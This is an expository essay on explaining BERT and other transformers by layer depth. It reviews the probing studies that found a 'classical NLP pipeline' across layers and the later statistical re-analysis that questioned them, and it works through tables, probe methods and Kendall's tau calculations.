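# Explaining Neural Networks by Layer Depth: The Critique and the Alternatives

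## What it means to explain a network by the depth of its layers

A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes on the result. Layer depth is a layer's position in that sequence, counted from the input. Researchers often explain a network by saying that its early layers perform one kind of processing and its later layers another. A depth explanation is an account like this, which assigns a kind of processing to a range of layers.

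The best-known example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) concluded that BERT holds surface information, such as sentence length, in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reached much the same conclusion with a different method. NLP stands for natural language processing, and the pipeline is the sequence of steps in older language software, which labelled the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, and then worked out who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing. The pipeline claim is that a language model handles surface form, syntax and meaning in that order, in successive layers.

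In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both studies and judged the evidence inconclusive. They noted that the picture was by then widely accepted, both among people who study BERT and among people who build applications on it. They also objected more generally that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" may not be the best way to explain what goes on inside BERT.

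These are separate complaints. Even if the measurements had shown a perfect order, with every syntactic task below every semantic one, we would still have to ask what it means for layer 6 to "do syntax" and whether saying so explains anything.

### What a language model holds at each layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller standard version of BERT). At the start, this vector carries no information about the neighbouring words. Each layer then produces an updated vector for every token, and the vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the initial vector for "are" contains nothing about the keys, but a few layers later it may contain the fact that the subject is plural.

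BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every other token and adds in a mixture of their information based on those weights. The second part is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, so only attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "are".

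Both parts add their results to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If x<sub>ℓ</sub> is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and f<sub>ℓ</sub> is whatever that layer contributes, then

x<sub>ℓ</sub> = x<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + f<sub>ℓ</sub>

and so the vector at any depth is the initial vector plus all the contributions up to that point. (This leaves out a rescaling step. BERT rescales after every addition, so for BERT the equation is only approximate.)

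The stream matters for depth explanations in two ways. First, information that one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The hidden state at layer 9 therefore includes what earlier layers added, and a fact found in it may have been there since layer 2. Second, the stream connects every layer to every later one, so layer 2 can supply information directly to layer 11 without the layers between changing it. An assembly line is a poor model of the network because each station receives only what the previous one passes along.

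BERT's developers trained it on about 3.3 billion words of English text to fill in hidden words, using the context on both sides, and to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original. The standard versions have 12 and 24 layers. The training included no explicit instruction in grammar, so it would be a real discovery if the categories of a linguistics textbook appeared in those layers in textbook order.

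To find out whether a layer's hidden states encode a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those states while the network itself stays fixed. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) give the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the hidden states of the five words in "The cat meows for dinner." Researchers can train a probe for each layer and compare scores across depth. A property that a probe can recover is called decodable.

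Much then depends on what a probe's success shows beyond the fact that a property can be decoded. According to Davies and Khakzar, the strong form of the assumption behind probing is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Tenney and colleagues were more careful, warning that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it, and that failing to find one does not show its absence.

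A second tool, the logit lens, needs no extra training. A language model ends with an output step that converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a hidden state from a middle layer, which gives the model's provisional prediction at that depth. For example, given "The keys to the cabinet", it could show the layer at which "are" overtakes "is" as the predicted next word. The method works because each layer adds its output to a shared vector, so the output step can often produce a meaningful prediction from that vector before the last layer. It misses information that the middle layers hold in a form the output step cannot decode.

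### Where the pipeline came from

The idea of processing language in stages is much older than BERT, and it began as a practical necessity in machine translation rather than as a theory of the mind. In the 1950s, the Cambridge botanist R. H. Richens worked on machine translation in his spare time. Richens (1959), in *Tigris and Euphrates*, compared human translators with machines and found the humans far more flexible in their methods. Sparck Jones (2000), in *R.H. Richens*, explains that the machines' practical limits forced designers to handle each type of information in a separate step, whereas a person can consider several types at once.

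Niu and colleagues cite this chapter to dispute the notion that a strict "classical" pipeline was ever the field's only approach. They write that the pioneers of machine translation believed each level of analysis should exercise restraint and pass as much ambiguity as possible to the next.

The chapter supports them only in part. Richens did let ambiguity pass through the analysis, even into the finished translation, and he expected syntax to leave some of it for semantic analysis to resolve. (The subject matter is needed, for example, to show when the English word "last" means a shoemaker's tool.) But according to Sparck Jones, he also thought that each stage should resolve as much as it could, which is close to the opposite of restraint. It seems safe to say that at least one early design in stages was looser than the later stereotype. Because Richens was only one man, it is less safe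 to say that the pioneers shared a doctrine.

An earlier survey, Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, covers the decades that followed. Most researchers before 1970 worked on syntax first. They knew that meaning mattered, but hoped to avoid part of the problem by choosing output words vague enough to cover several senses. Some groups instead let semantic patterns guide the analysis. In the 1970s, several speech-understanding projects combined top-down with bottom-up processing, while the builders of database query systems moved towards modular designs that combined a standard syntax component with an exchangeable vocabulary, semantics and model of the subject. Sparck Jones calls the period from the late 1970s to the late 1980s the grammatico-logical phase, in which syntax guided the analysis and the output was a logical formula. Niu and colleagues trace the pipeline view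 to this phase.

They also trace it to psychology. In the same period, Merrill Garrett's work on sentence production (1975 and 1980) and Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) encouraged the view that people process language in separate modules. A module in Fodor's sense is a specialised system that works quickly and has little access to information elsewhere in the mind. A syntactic module would parse a sentence without first checking whether it was plausible.

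According to Niu and colleagues, researchers began to qualify the strict pipeline almost at once. William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler (1987) described processing as "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic". Willem Levelt (1989) called it "incremental", meaning that a later stage can start on a fragment before the earlier stage has finished the whole. On this account, even researchers who worked with stages treated the strict pipeline as a convenient abstraction.

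Garrett and Levelt were writing about speaking, where the stages run from an intended message to articulated sounds. Researchers attributed the opposite order to BERT, from the form of the words to their meaning. Evidence for stages in production is not by itself evidence that comprehension goes through the same stages in reverse.

Work on images probably also encouraged this view. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the insides of language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that many early probing papers found local features in the lower layers, echoing earlier findings in computer vision. Anyone who knew the vision findings had a reason to expect simple features in BERT's lower layers and complicated ones in its upper layers, whatever they believed about the human mind.

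### What "pseudo-cognitive" means

Niu and colleagues use the word in their abstract without defining it. They most plausibly mean that researchers attach the vocabulary of mental stages to layer numbers without evidence that the stages exist. This fits the rest of their argument, in which they describe the pipeline as something people have projected onto BERT and allow that BERT resembles one only insofar as we view it through the field's own names for its tasks. A phrase like "the syntactic stage" sounds explanatory because it draws on a theory of how people understand sentences. That theory doesn't justify using the phrase for BERT unless someone has shown that BERT has such a stage, and the theory has less authority in the first place if psychologists had already qualified it.

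Judging by their wording alone, I think the charge doesn't fit the two original papers very well, because Tenney and colleagues compare BERT with software, and Jawahar and colleagues with the tree structures of linguistics.

Neither paper argues that BERT understands a sentence the way a person does. Some mental vocabulary appears, as when Tenney and colleagues describe how "beliefs" about a sentence develop over the layers, but a reader can take that as shorthand. The label fits the popular picture of BERT better than it fits the papers' main claims.

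Cognitive vocabulary is not a fault in itself. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), liken part of what a band of middle layers holds to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the comparison from the perspective of neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* An explanation becomes pseudo-cognitive when it rests entirely on the mental term and no independent evidence ties that term to the layers.

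### Four readings of a layer claim

One problem is that "layer 8 does subject–verb agreement" can mean at least four things. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb in sentences like this one and trained a classifier at each layer of BERT to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. With one misleading noun between subject and verb, the score was highest at layer 8 of 12. What does this result show about layer 8?

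On the weakest reading, agreement is decodable at that layer, meaning that a probe can recover the subject's number from the hidden state at the verb's position. A good probe score is the right evidence for this, provided it is clearly better than the score on an untrained network or on the initial word vectors. The choice of token matters because "keys" is plural in form, so a probe can recover its number at that token from the start. The interesting question is at which layer that information becomes available at the verb's position.

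A stronger reading is that the network computes agreement at layer 8. Since the residual stream accumulates, a high score at layer 8 cannot establish this, and even a jump in the score between layers 7 and 8 is only suggestive. Layer 8 may have just rearranged information that was already there in a form the probe could not detect. Better evidence would come from testing the layer's own contribution, the term f<sub>8</sub> in the sum. If deleting that term at the verb's position removes the subject's number from the hidden state, and deleting other layers' terms does not, that is good evidence that layer 8 put it there.

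Showing that a network uses what it computes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal state, because a network can compute something and never draw on it again. For example, one can run BERT on "The key to the cabinet", followed by a masked verb, and copy the hidden state at the verb's position in layer 8 into the run on "The keys to the cabinet". If BERT now fills in "is" where it had filled in "are", its prediction depends on what that state contains. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that rigorous experiments of this type are possible on neural networks but not on human brains.

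Even this result shows only that some part of the network after layer 8 depends on the information, and that part could be layer 11. To show that a particular layer uses the information, one would have to alter only that layer's input and leave the stream unchanged for all the other layers.

The most demanding reading is that layer 8 handles agreement as a stage in human processing would. Supporting it requires evidence about people as well as BERT. First, people must have a distinct stage that settles agreement, which the critics of modularity disputed. Second, the layer must share the features that distinguish that stage from others. A syntactic module of Fodor's kind would ignore plausibility, so one could vary a sentence's plausibility while keeping its grammar fixed, and check whether the layer's contribution to agreement changes. One could also compare errors. People sometimes say "the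 key to the cabinets are", and a network that made errors on the same sentences would be a better candidate than one that made errors on others. Shared errors would not prove the claim, however, since a system with no stages might make them too.

Most of the 2019 evidence for the pipeline claim was evidence of decodability. People often reported it in words that suggest computation or use ("BERT does syntax in the middle"), and the comparison with human stages is a stronger claim still. Decodability can hold even if that comparison is wrong, so refuting the comparison doesn't refute decodability, nor does demonstrating decodability establish the comparison.

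### Depth without a theory of mind

A depth explanation need not be cognitive. Within a single pass through the network, layer 3 cannot use a result that layer 9 produces. Any calculation that depends on another must come later, so it is reasonable to look for some structure along the depth of the network. But the boundaries in that structure need not fall where a linguist or a psychologist would draw them. One range of layers might assemble word fragments into usable units, and another might do little except sharpen the final probabilities. Researchers who delete and swap layers have proposed stages roughly like these, which correspond to nothing in Garrett or Fodor.

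Experiments on the network determine whether an account like that is right. The word "pseudo-cognitive" does not count against it, but the other half of the 2022 objection might. Niu and colleagues argue that the published data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel stripes through all of BERT's layers. If BERT works that way, dividing its linguistic work by depth will describe it badly, whatever the parts are called.

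## The probing studies that found a language pipeline in BERT

Evidence that language models order linguistic information by depth slightly predates the BERT studies. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) trained language models of three designs, including a six-layer transformer, and tested what linguistic information could be recovered from each layer. Part-of-speech probes scored about 97% in all three designs and did best near the bottom (at the second layer of the transformer). Probes for phrase structure did best at the same layer or a higher one. Matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to worked best near the top, where the method found the right noun 52 to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for a simple rule that picks the first noun in the sentence that agrees with the pronoun in number.

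Peters and colleagues compared this to the hierarchy of features in image networks, but they also gave a more specific reason: identifying a phrase takes more context than tagging a word, and the noun a pronoun refers to is often further away still. This explanation is based on distance, so it predicts a different order from "syntax, then meaning" whenever a syntactic task needs distant words or a semantic task needs only nearby ones.

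These models all learned by predicting the next word from the words on one side of it. BERT's training used the context on both sides, so it was unclear whether BERT would show the same order.

### Ten tasks on twelve layers

Jawahar and colleagues studied the 12-layer version of BERT. They took their ten tasks, and the labels "surface", "syntactic" and "semantic", from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* by Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), who had built each task from sentences in a corpus of books, with 100,000 for training a probe and 10,000 for testing it.

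BERT places a special marker before the first word, and Jawahar and colleagues used the marker's hidden state at each layer as a summary of the whole sentence. Each probe received one such vector per sentence. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent. The "guessing" column, from Conneau and colleagues, gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Label | What the probe predicts | Guessing | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
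|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 20.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Word content | surface | which of 1,000 listed words it contains | 0.5 | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | syntactic | the number of levels in its parse tree | 17.9 | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | syntactic | the sequence of its largest phrases | 5.0 | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
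| Word-order swap | syntactic | whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.0 | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | whether the main verb is past or present | 50.0 | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject number | semantic | whether the main subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object number | semantic | whether the direct object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
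| Odd word | semantic | whether a random noun or verb has taken another's place | 50.0 | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | whether its two clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

These results seem to support the surface part of the pipeline claim. Both surface tasks peak by layer 4, and the score for sentence length then falls by 27 points. The division between syntax and meaning is much harder to see. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. Only the odd-word task peaks at the top. Niu and colleagues base their statistical objections on this overlap.

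The labels are also imprecise. Conneau and colleagues counted tense and number as semantic because both depend on what a sentence describes, but acknowledged that the boundary was "somewhat arbitrary". Many linguists would count number as grammar instead, which would leave even less of a semantic group at the top.

A probe can also do well on tense without finding the main verb, because in 95% of the test sentences the main verb has the most common tense in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues found that a probe could reach 89.1% from a plain average of word vectors, which contains no information about word order. BERT's best layer scores only about one point higher. The tense scores are therefore weak evidence of where BERT identifies the main verb, or whether it does.

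Using a single summary vector also affects the results. The marker's vector starts out the same for every sentence, so any information about the words has to reach it through attention. The score for word content jumps from 24.9% at layer 1 to 65.0% at layer 2, most likely because this information is reaching the marker, since each word's own vector identified it from the beginning. A late peak on another task could partly have the same cause, if the network computes something early at one position and copies it to the marker several layers later.

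### The untrained network

A network with random weights still mixes information between tokens, and a probe can sometimes use the result. Jawahar and colleagues therefore also ran every probe on an untrained copy of BERT and reported the difference between the two models at each layer.

The untrained copy does no better than chance on the word-order, odd-word and swapped-clause tasks at the layers where the trained one peaks, so all of BERT's advantage over chance on these tasks comes from training. On tense, the untrained copy scores 62% at layer 9, against 90% for the trained network. But on sentence length the untrained copy does better, scoring about 91% at layer 12 against 69.5% for the trained one. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the network store more complex information at the expense of simple properties like length.

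This baseline can also change which layer looks best. If we choose the layer with the largest gain over the untrained copy instead of the highest raw score, subject number moves from layer 6 to layer 9, and top constituents moves from layer 7 to a tie between layers 9 and 10. Object number moves from layer 7 to layer 1, because the untrained copy happens to score close to chance there and well above it at layer 2. The best layer for the other seven tasks doesn't change. It isn't obvious which ranking is right, since raw scores measure how easily a property can be recovered from each layer, while gains measure how much training contributed.

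### Agreement across misleading nouns

The subject–verb agreement test builds on *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019), which hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether BERT gave a higher score to the correct form or the incorrect one ("have" or "has", for example). Goldberg used BERT's own predictions rather than a probe. BERT chose correctly about 97% of the time, even with four nouns between the subject and the verb that differed in number from the subject. Jawahar and colleagues trained an agreement probe for each layer on the hidden state at the masked verb, using sentences from the same collection as Goldberg.

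| Misleading nouns | Probe, layer 1 | Probe, layer 7 | Probe, layer 8 | Probe, layer 9 | BERT's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | not tested |
| 1 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 97 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 97 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 96 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 97 |

With no misleading noun, the choice of layer makes little difference after the first few. As the number of misleading nouns grows, layer 8 begins to outperform layer 7, and with three or four, layer 9 does best. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance dependencies. This fits Peters and colleagues' distance explanation fairly well, because the best layer moves up as the sentences get harder even though the task remains syntactic.

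The probe's absolute scores are strangely low, though. Random guessing would get 50%, but at layer 1 the probe gets 20% on the hardest sentences, so it is systematically wrong, probably because it has learned to follow the nearest noun. Even at layer 12, with one misleading noun, it scores only 62.8%. BERT makes its own prediction from the same hidden state and is right about 97% of the time, although the comparison is rough because Goldberg left out some sentences, including those with "is" and "are". The subject's number must therefore be recoverable from that state in most cases, even though the probe often fails to recover it. The results show the layer at which this probe succeeds most often, which may differ from the layer at which the information first appears.

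### Phrases and trees

Two smaller experiments in the same paper provide evidence about where BERT represents syntax. In the first, Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 phrases of known type (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), built a vector for each from its first and last tokens, and clustered the vectors into ten groups without using the types. They then scored how well the groups matched the types, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was highest at layer 1, 0.38, and had dropped to 0.16 by layer 8.

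Phrase type is a syntactic property, so this result puts some syntax in the lowest layers of the network. It need not contradict the middle-layer peak for top constituents, because clustering detects the properties that dominate a vector, whereas a trained probe can find a property that makes up only a small part of it. But whether syntax appears in the middle layers depends on which syntactic property one measures and which method one uses.

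The second experiment tried to reconstruct BERT's sentence vectors by combining word vectors according to each word's position, such as its place in left-to-right order or in a parse tree. Parse trees gave the closest reconstruction at every layer from 5 to 12, but the advantage was small. At layer 12, the error was 0.028 for parse trees, 0.031 for left-to-right order and 0.034 for random trees. Jawahar and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT composes sentences in a tree-like way.

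### Edge probing

The second study used edge probing, a more uniform method that *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) had introduced shortly before. Edge probing turns each task into labelling one stretch of words or the link between two stretches. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the probe receives the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" and has to label Mary as the one who pushes. It doesn't receive the vectors for the rest of the sentence, so if the label depends on other words, the network must already have carried information from those words into the vectors the probe receives.

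The probe is a small two-layer network. The experimenters scored every task with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The table gives the results of Tenney, Xia and colleagues for the 24-layer BERT, first from its initial word vectors and then from a mixture of all its layers.

| Task | Example of what the probe labels | Word vectors only | All layers |
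|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | in "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | in "Mary pushed John", John is the one pushed | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it" are the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
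| Proto-roles | Mary was aware of pushing John | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | the pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The word vectors alone score above 75 on six of the eight tasks. A study of depth can only examine the improvement that later layers add, which is about five or six points for entities and proto-roles.

### Mixing weights, cumulative scoring and expected layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick then asked which layers the improvement comes from. They used two measures rather than simply probing the layers one at a time, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and the network may discard some of it in higher layers.

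The first takes up a technique from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced an earlier language model called ELMo. The probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from every layer:

h = γ (s<sub>0</sub>x<sub>0</sub> + s<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>L</sub>x<sub>L</sub>)

Here x<sub>ℓ</sub> is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ, x<sub>0</sub> is its initial word vector, L is the number of layers and γ is an overall scale. The mixing weights s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>L</sub> are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them together with the rest of its parameters, one set for each task, and a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for that task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

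centre of gravity = 0·s<sub>0</sub> + 1·s<sub>1</sub> + … + L·s<sub>L</sub>

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first sees only the word vectors, the next sees those and layer 1, the next adds layer 2, and so on to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement when that layer becomes available:

Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

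The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (1·Δ<sub>1</sub> + 2·Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + L·Δ<sub>L</sub>) / (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>L</sub>)

It is roughly the depth at which the probe first gets an example right. The formula leaves out examples the probe gets right from the word vectors alone, and those it never gets right.

Suppose a network has four layers, and the cumulative scores on some task are 70 from the word vectors and then 82, 88, 90 and 90. The gains are 12, 6, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (12 + 12 + 6 + 0) / 20 = 1.5. Suppose also that the mixing weights for the same task, starting from the word vectors, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.7. Most of the improvement over the word vectors comes at layer 1, but layer 3 gets the largest weight when the probe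 can use every layer.

An average can hide a lot. In a network of 24 layers, a task that improves by the same amount at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, and so does a task whose whole improvement is split between layers 12 and 13. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far each set of weights or gains departs from an even spread. (They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every layer counts equally and grows as a few layers dominate.)

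### What the two measures showed

Tenney and colleagues found that the order in the 24-layer BERT was, on average, part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and then coreference. They found the same general order in the 12-layer version.

That sequence contains five of the eight tasks. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the scores improved gradually across nearly all layers, so these tasks have no clear position. The abstract places entity labelling between parsing and semantic roles, but its expected layer is low because layer 1 resolves many of the examples and later layers gradually resolve the rest. Tenney and colleagues observed that syntactic information is generally easier to localise than semantic information. They left open whether BERT represents meaning poorly or meaning is inherently harder to localise.

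The two measures also point to different depths. For many tasks, the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Niu and colleagues later noted that the gain peaks within the first four layers on all eight tasks, and in the first layer on six of them. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to the many examples that can be guessed from shallow statistics, and said that only the difficult ones need later layers.

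Results from the earlier edge-probing paper make this plausible. When Tenney, Xia and colleagues let a probe on ELMo's plain word vectors also see the two words on each side, it closed 79% of the gap between those vectors and the full ELMo model. A layer that only mixes in neighbouring words could therefore produce a large gain on most tasks. If so, the expected layer partly measures what share of a test set is easy. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the original findings but showed that changing the mix of short-range and long-range examples can reorder the tasks.

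Tenney and colleagues also compared the two sizes of BERT and described a "stretching effect", in which a task occupies roughly the same relative position in both networks. A task concentrated near layer 6 of the 12-layer model would be concentrated near layer 12 of the 24-layer model. So a task does not seem to need a fixed number of steps, and a layer number means little without the size of the network. ELMo, which has only two layers above its word vectors, showed no comparable order, because its first layer was the most informative for every task.

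### "He smoked Toronto"

Besides averaging over thousands of examples, Tenney and colleagues followed single sentences through the 12-layer BERT. They chose sentences with at least two labels that were difficult for the probes, since most labels are uninteresting to trace (89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct from the word vectors). At each layer, they recorded the probability the cumulative probe gave each candidate label.

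One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". "Smoked" here means beat soundly, so "Toronto" is a baseball team. The entity probe at first labels it as a place, which is reasonable for the word alone. By layer 2 or 3, according to Tenney and colleagues' poster for the paper, the role probe has identified Toronto as the thing being smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity probe changes its label from place to organisation.

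In a strict pipeline, this order would be reversed, and the network would finish determining a named entity's type before it began determining the entity's role in the event. Tenney and colleagues interpret the example as a later, more semantic decision helping to revise an earlier one. The network can do this without sending information backwards, because layer 5 can use what layer 3 computed and overwrite what layer 1 left in the residual stream.

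The trace shows only the order of events. The two probes are separate classifiers, and nobody altered the information about Toronto's role to see whether the entity label would also change. Words like "playoffs" and "hits" might have been enough to change the label from city to team.

A second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", followed the textbook order more closely. "China Today" is a television network, but the probes first label "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity type changes to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and the probes identify the network as the one doing the blacking out in layers 6 to 9. Another sentence in the appendix reverses the order again. The entity probe classifies a different "today" as the title of a television programme by layer 4, and the phrase type and part of speech change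 only afterwards. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the pipeline order holds in the aggregate, but that individual decisions can depend on each other in almost any order.

They called the study exploratory and said that further work was needed to establish whether its trends held beyond BERT. Because a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe detects, they recommended combining probing with behavioural tests. Later research still focused heavily on BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that 30% of the results came from BERT alone.

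## The re-analysis that questioned the pipeline explanation

Both 2019 BERT studies drew their conclusions mainly by inspecting tables and charts. Niu and colleagues ran statistical tests on the same published results and built a new probe that could show which words a task depends on as well as which layers. They objected that the earlier studies seemed only to have confirmed what the researchers were looking for. They set aside the wider dispute over whether probing can work at all.

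### Kendall's tau on the ten tasks

The re-analysis used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings of the tasks in Jawahar and colleagues' results. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). The first ranking follows the pipeline claim, giving every surface task a 1, every syntactic task a 2 and every semantic task a 3. The second ranks the tasks by the layer at which each task's probe scored highest.

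To work out tau by hand, take every pair of tasks with different labels. If the task that belongs later in the pipeline also peaks at a higher layer, the pair is concordant. If it peaks at a lower layer, the pair is discordant, and if both peak at the same layer, the pair is a tie. The two surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4, below all eight of the others, which gives 16 concordant pairs. The remaining 15 pairs match a syntactic task with a semantic one (best layers in brackets):

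| | Subject number (6) | Object number (7) | Tense (9) | Swapped clauses (9) | Odd word (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth (6) | tie | concordant | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| Top constituents (7) | discordant | tie | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| Word-order swap (9) | discordant | discordant | tie | tie | concordant |

So there are 8 concordant and 3 discordant pairs without the surface tasks, and 24 and 3 with them. If C and D are these two counts, n is the number of all possible pairs, and t<sub>label</sub> and t<sub>layer</sub> are the numbers of pairs that share a label or a best layer, then

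τ = (C − D) / √((n − t<sub>label</sub>)(n − t<sub>layer</sub>))

The ten tasks form 45 pairs, of which 14 share a label and 5 share a best layer, so τ = 21 / √(31 × 40) = 0.596. Without the surface group, the remaining eight tasks form 28 pairs, of which 13 share a label and 5 share a best layer, so τ = 5 / √(15 × 23) = 0.269. Niu and colleagues call 0.596 a moderate correlation and 0.269 a weak one, and conclude that only the surface tasks are distinct from the others.

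The re-analysis also assigned each task to a different layer, choosing the arrangement with the highest combined accuracy. Under this constraint, tau was 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 for the subset of eight. Within that subset, 8 pairs of syntactic and semantic tasks fell in one order and 7 in the other.

The paper gives no significance level for the 0.269, but a count that is not in the paper shows that chance could easily produce it. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight tasks to call syntactic, 20 fit the best layers at least as well as the real labels do, so random labels would do this well more than a third of the time. With all ten tasks, only 50 of the 2,520 possible labellings, or about 2%, do as well as the real one, so the order as a whole is unlikely to be an accident.

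The best layers are themselves uncertain. Niu and colleagues point out that the tense probe's accuracy varies by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. On a test set of 10,000 sentences, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. They take the small variation as a reason to distrust probe accuracy, but it is also a reason to distrust their own tau, which depends only on each task's best layer. If the tense probe had scored 0.3 points higher at layer 6, tau for the eight tasks would have been 0.054, whereas the same improvement at layer 11 would have raised it to 0.310.

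### The correlation of 0.933

The critics found the results of Tenney and colleagues harder to dismiss. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, to compare several measures with the order of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two sets of numbers were unrelated.

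| Measure for each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Unevenness of the gains across layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How steadily the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline almost perfectly. Niu and colleagues nevertheless discount it, for two reasons.

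The critics' statistical objection is that layer numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may change the hidden states far more than the step from layer 20 to layer 21. The expected layer treats all these steps as equal and multiplies each gain by its layer number, so a one-point gain at layer 24 adds as much to the numerator as a 24-point gain at layer 1. The critics compare this to torque, the turning force on a lever, where a small weight far from the pivot can balance a large one close to it.

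The other objection is that the most semantic tasks have no single location for an average to find. Suppose a task makes half of its total gain at layer 1 and the other half evenly over layers 2 to 24. The average of 2 to 24 is 13, so the expected layer is ½ × 1 + ½ × 13 = 7. But layer 7 contributes only about 2% of the gain, the same as every other layer after the first.

The −0.869 in the table means that tasks later in the pipeline order have gains spread more evenly across the layers. Since most tasks gain heavily in the first few layers, spreading the gains out moves the expected layer towards the middle of the network. The expected layer could therefore rise from task to task even if no task had a later stage of its own. Niu and colleagues also report that a task's difficulty is strongly correlated with how evenly its gains are spread, so it is difficult to separate "semantic", "hard"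 and "spread out" with these eight tasks.

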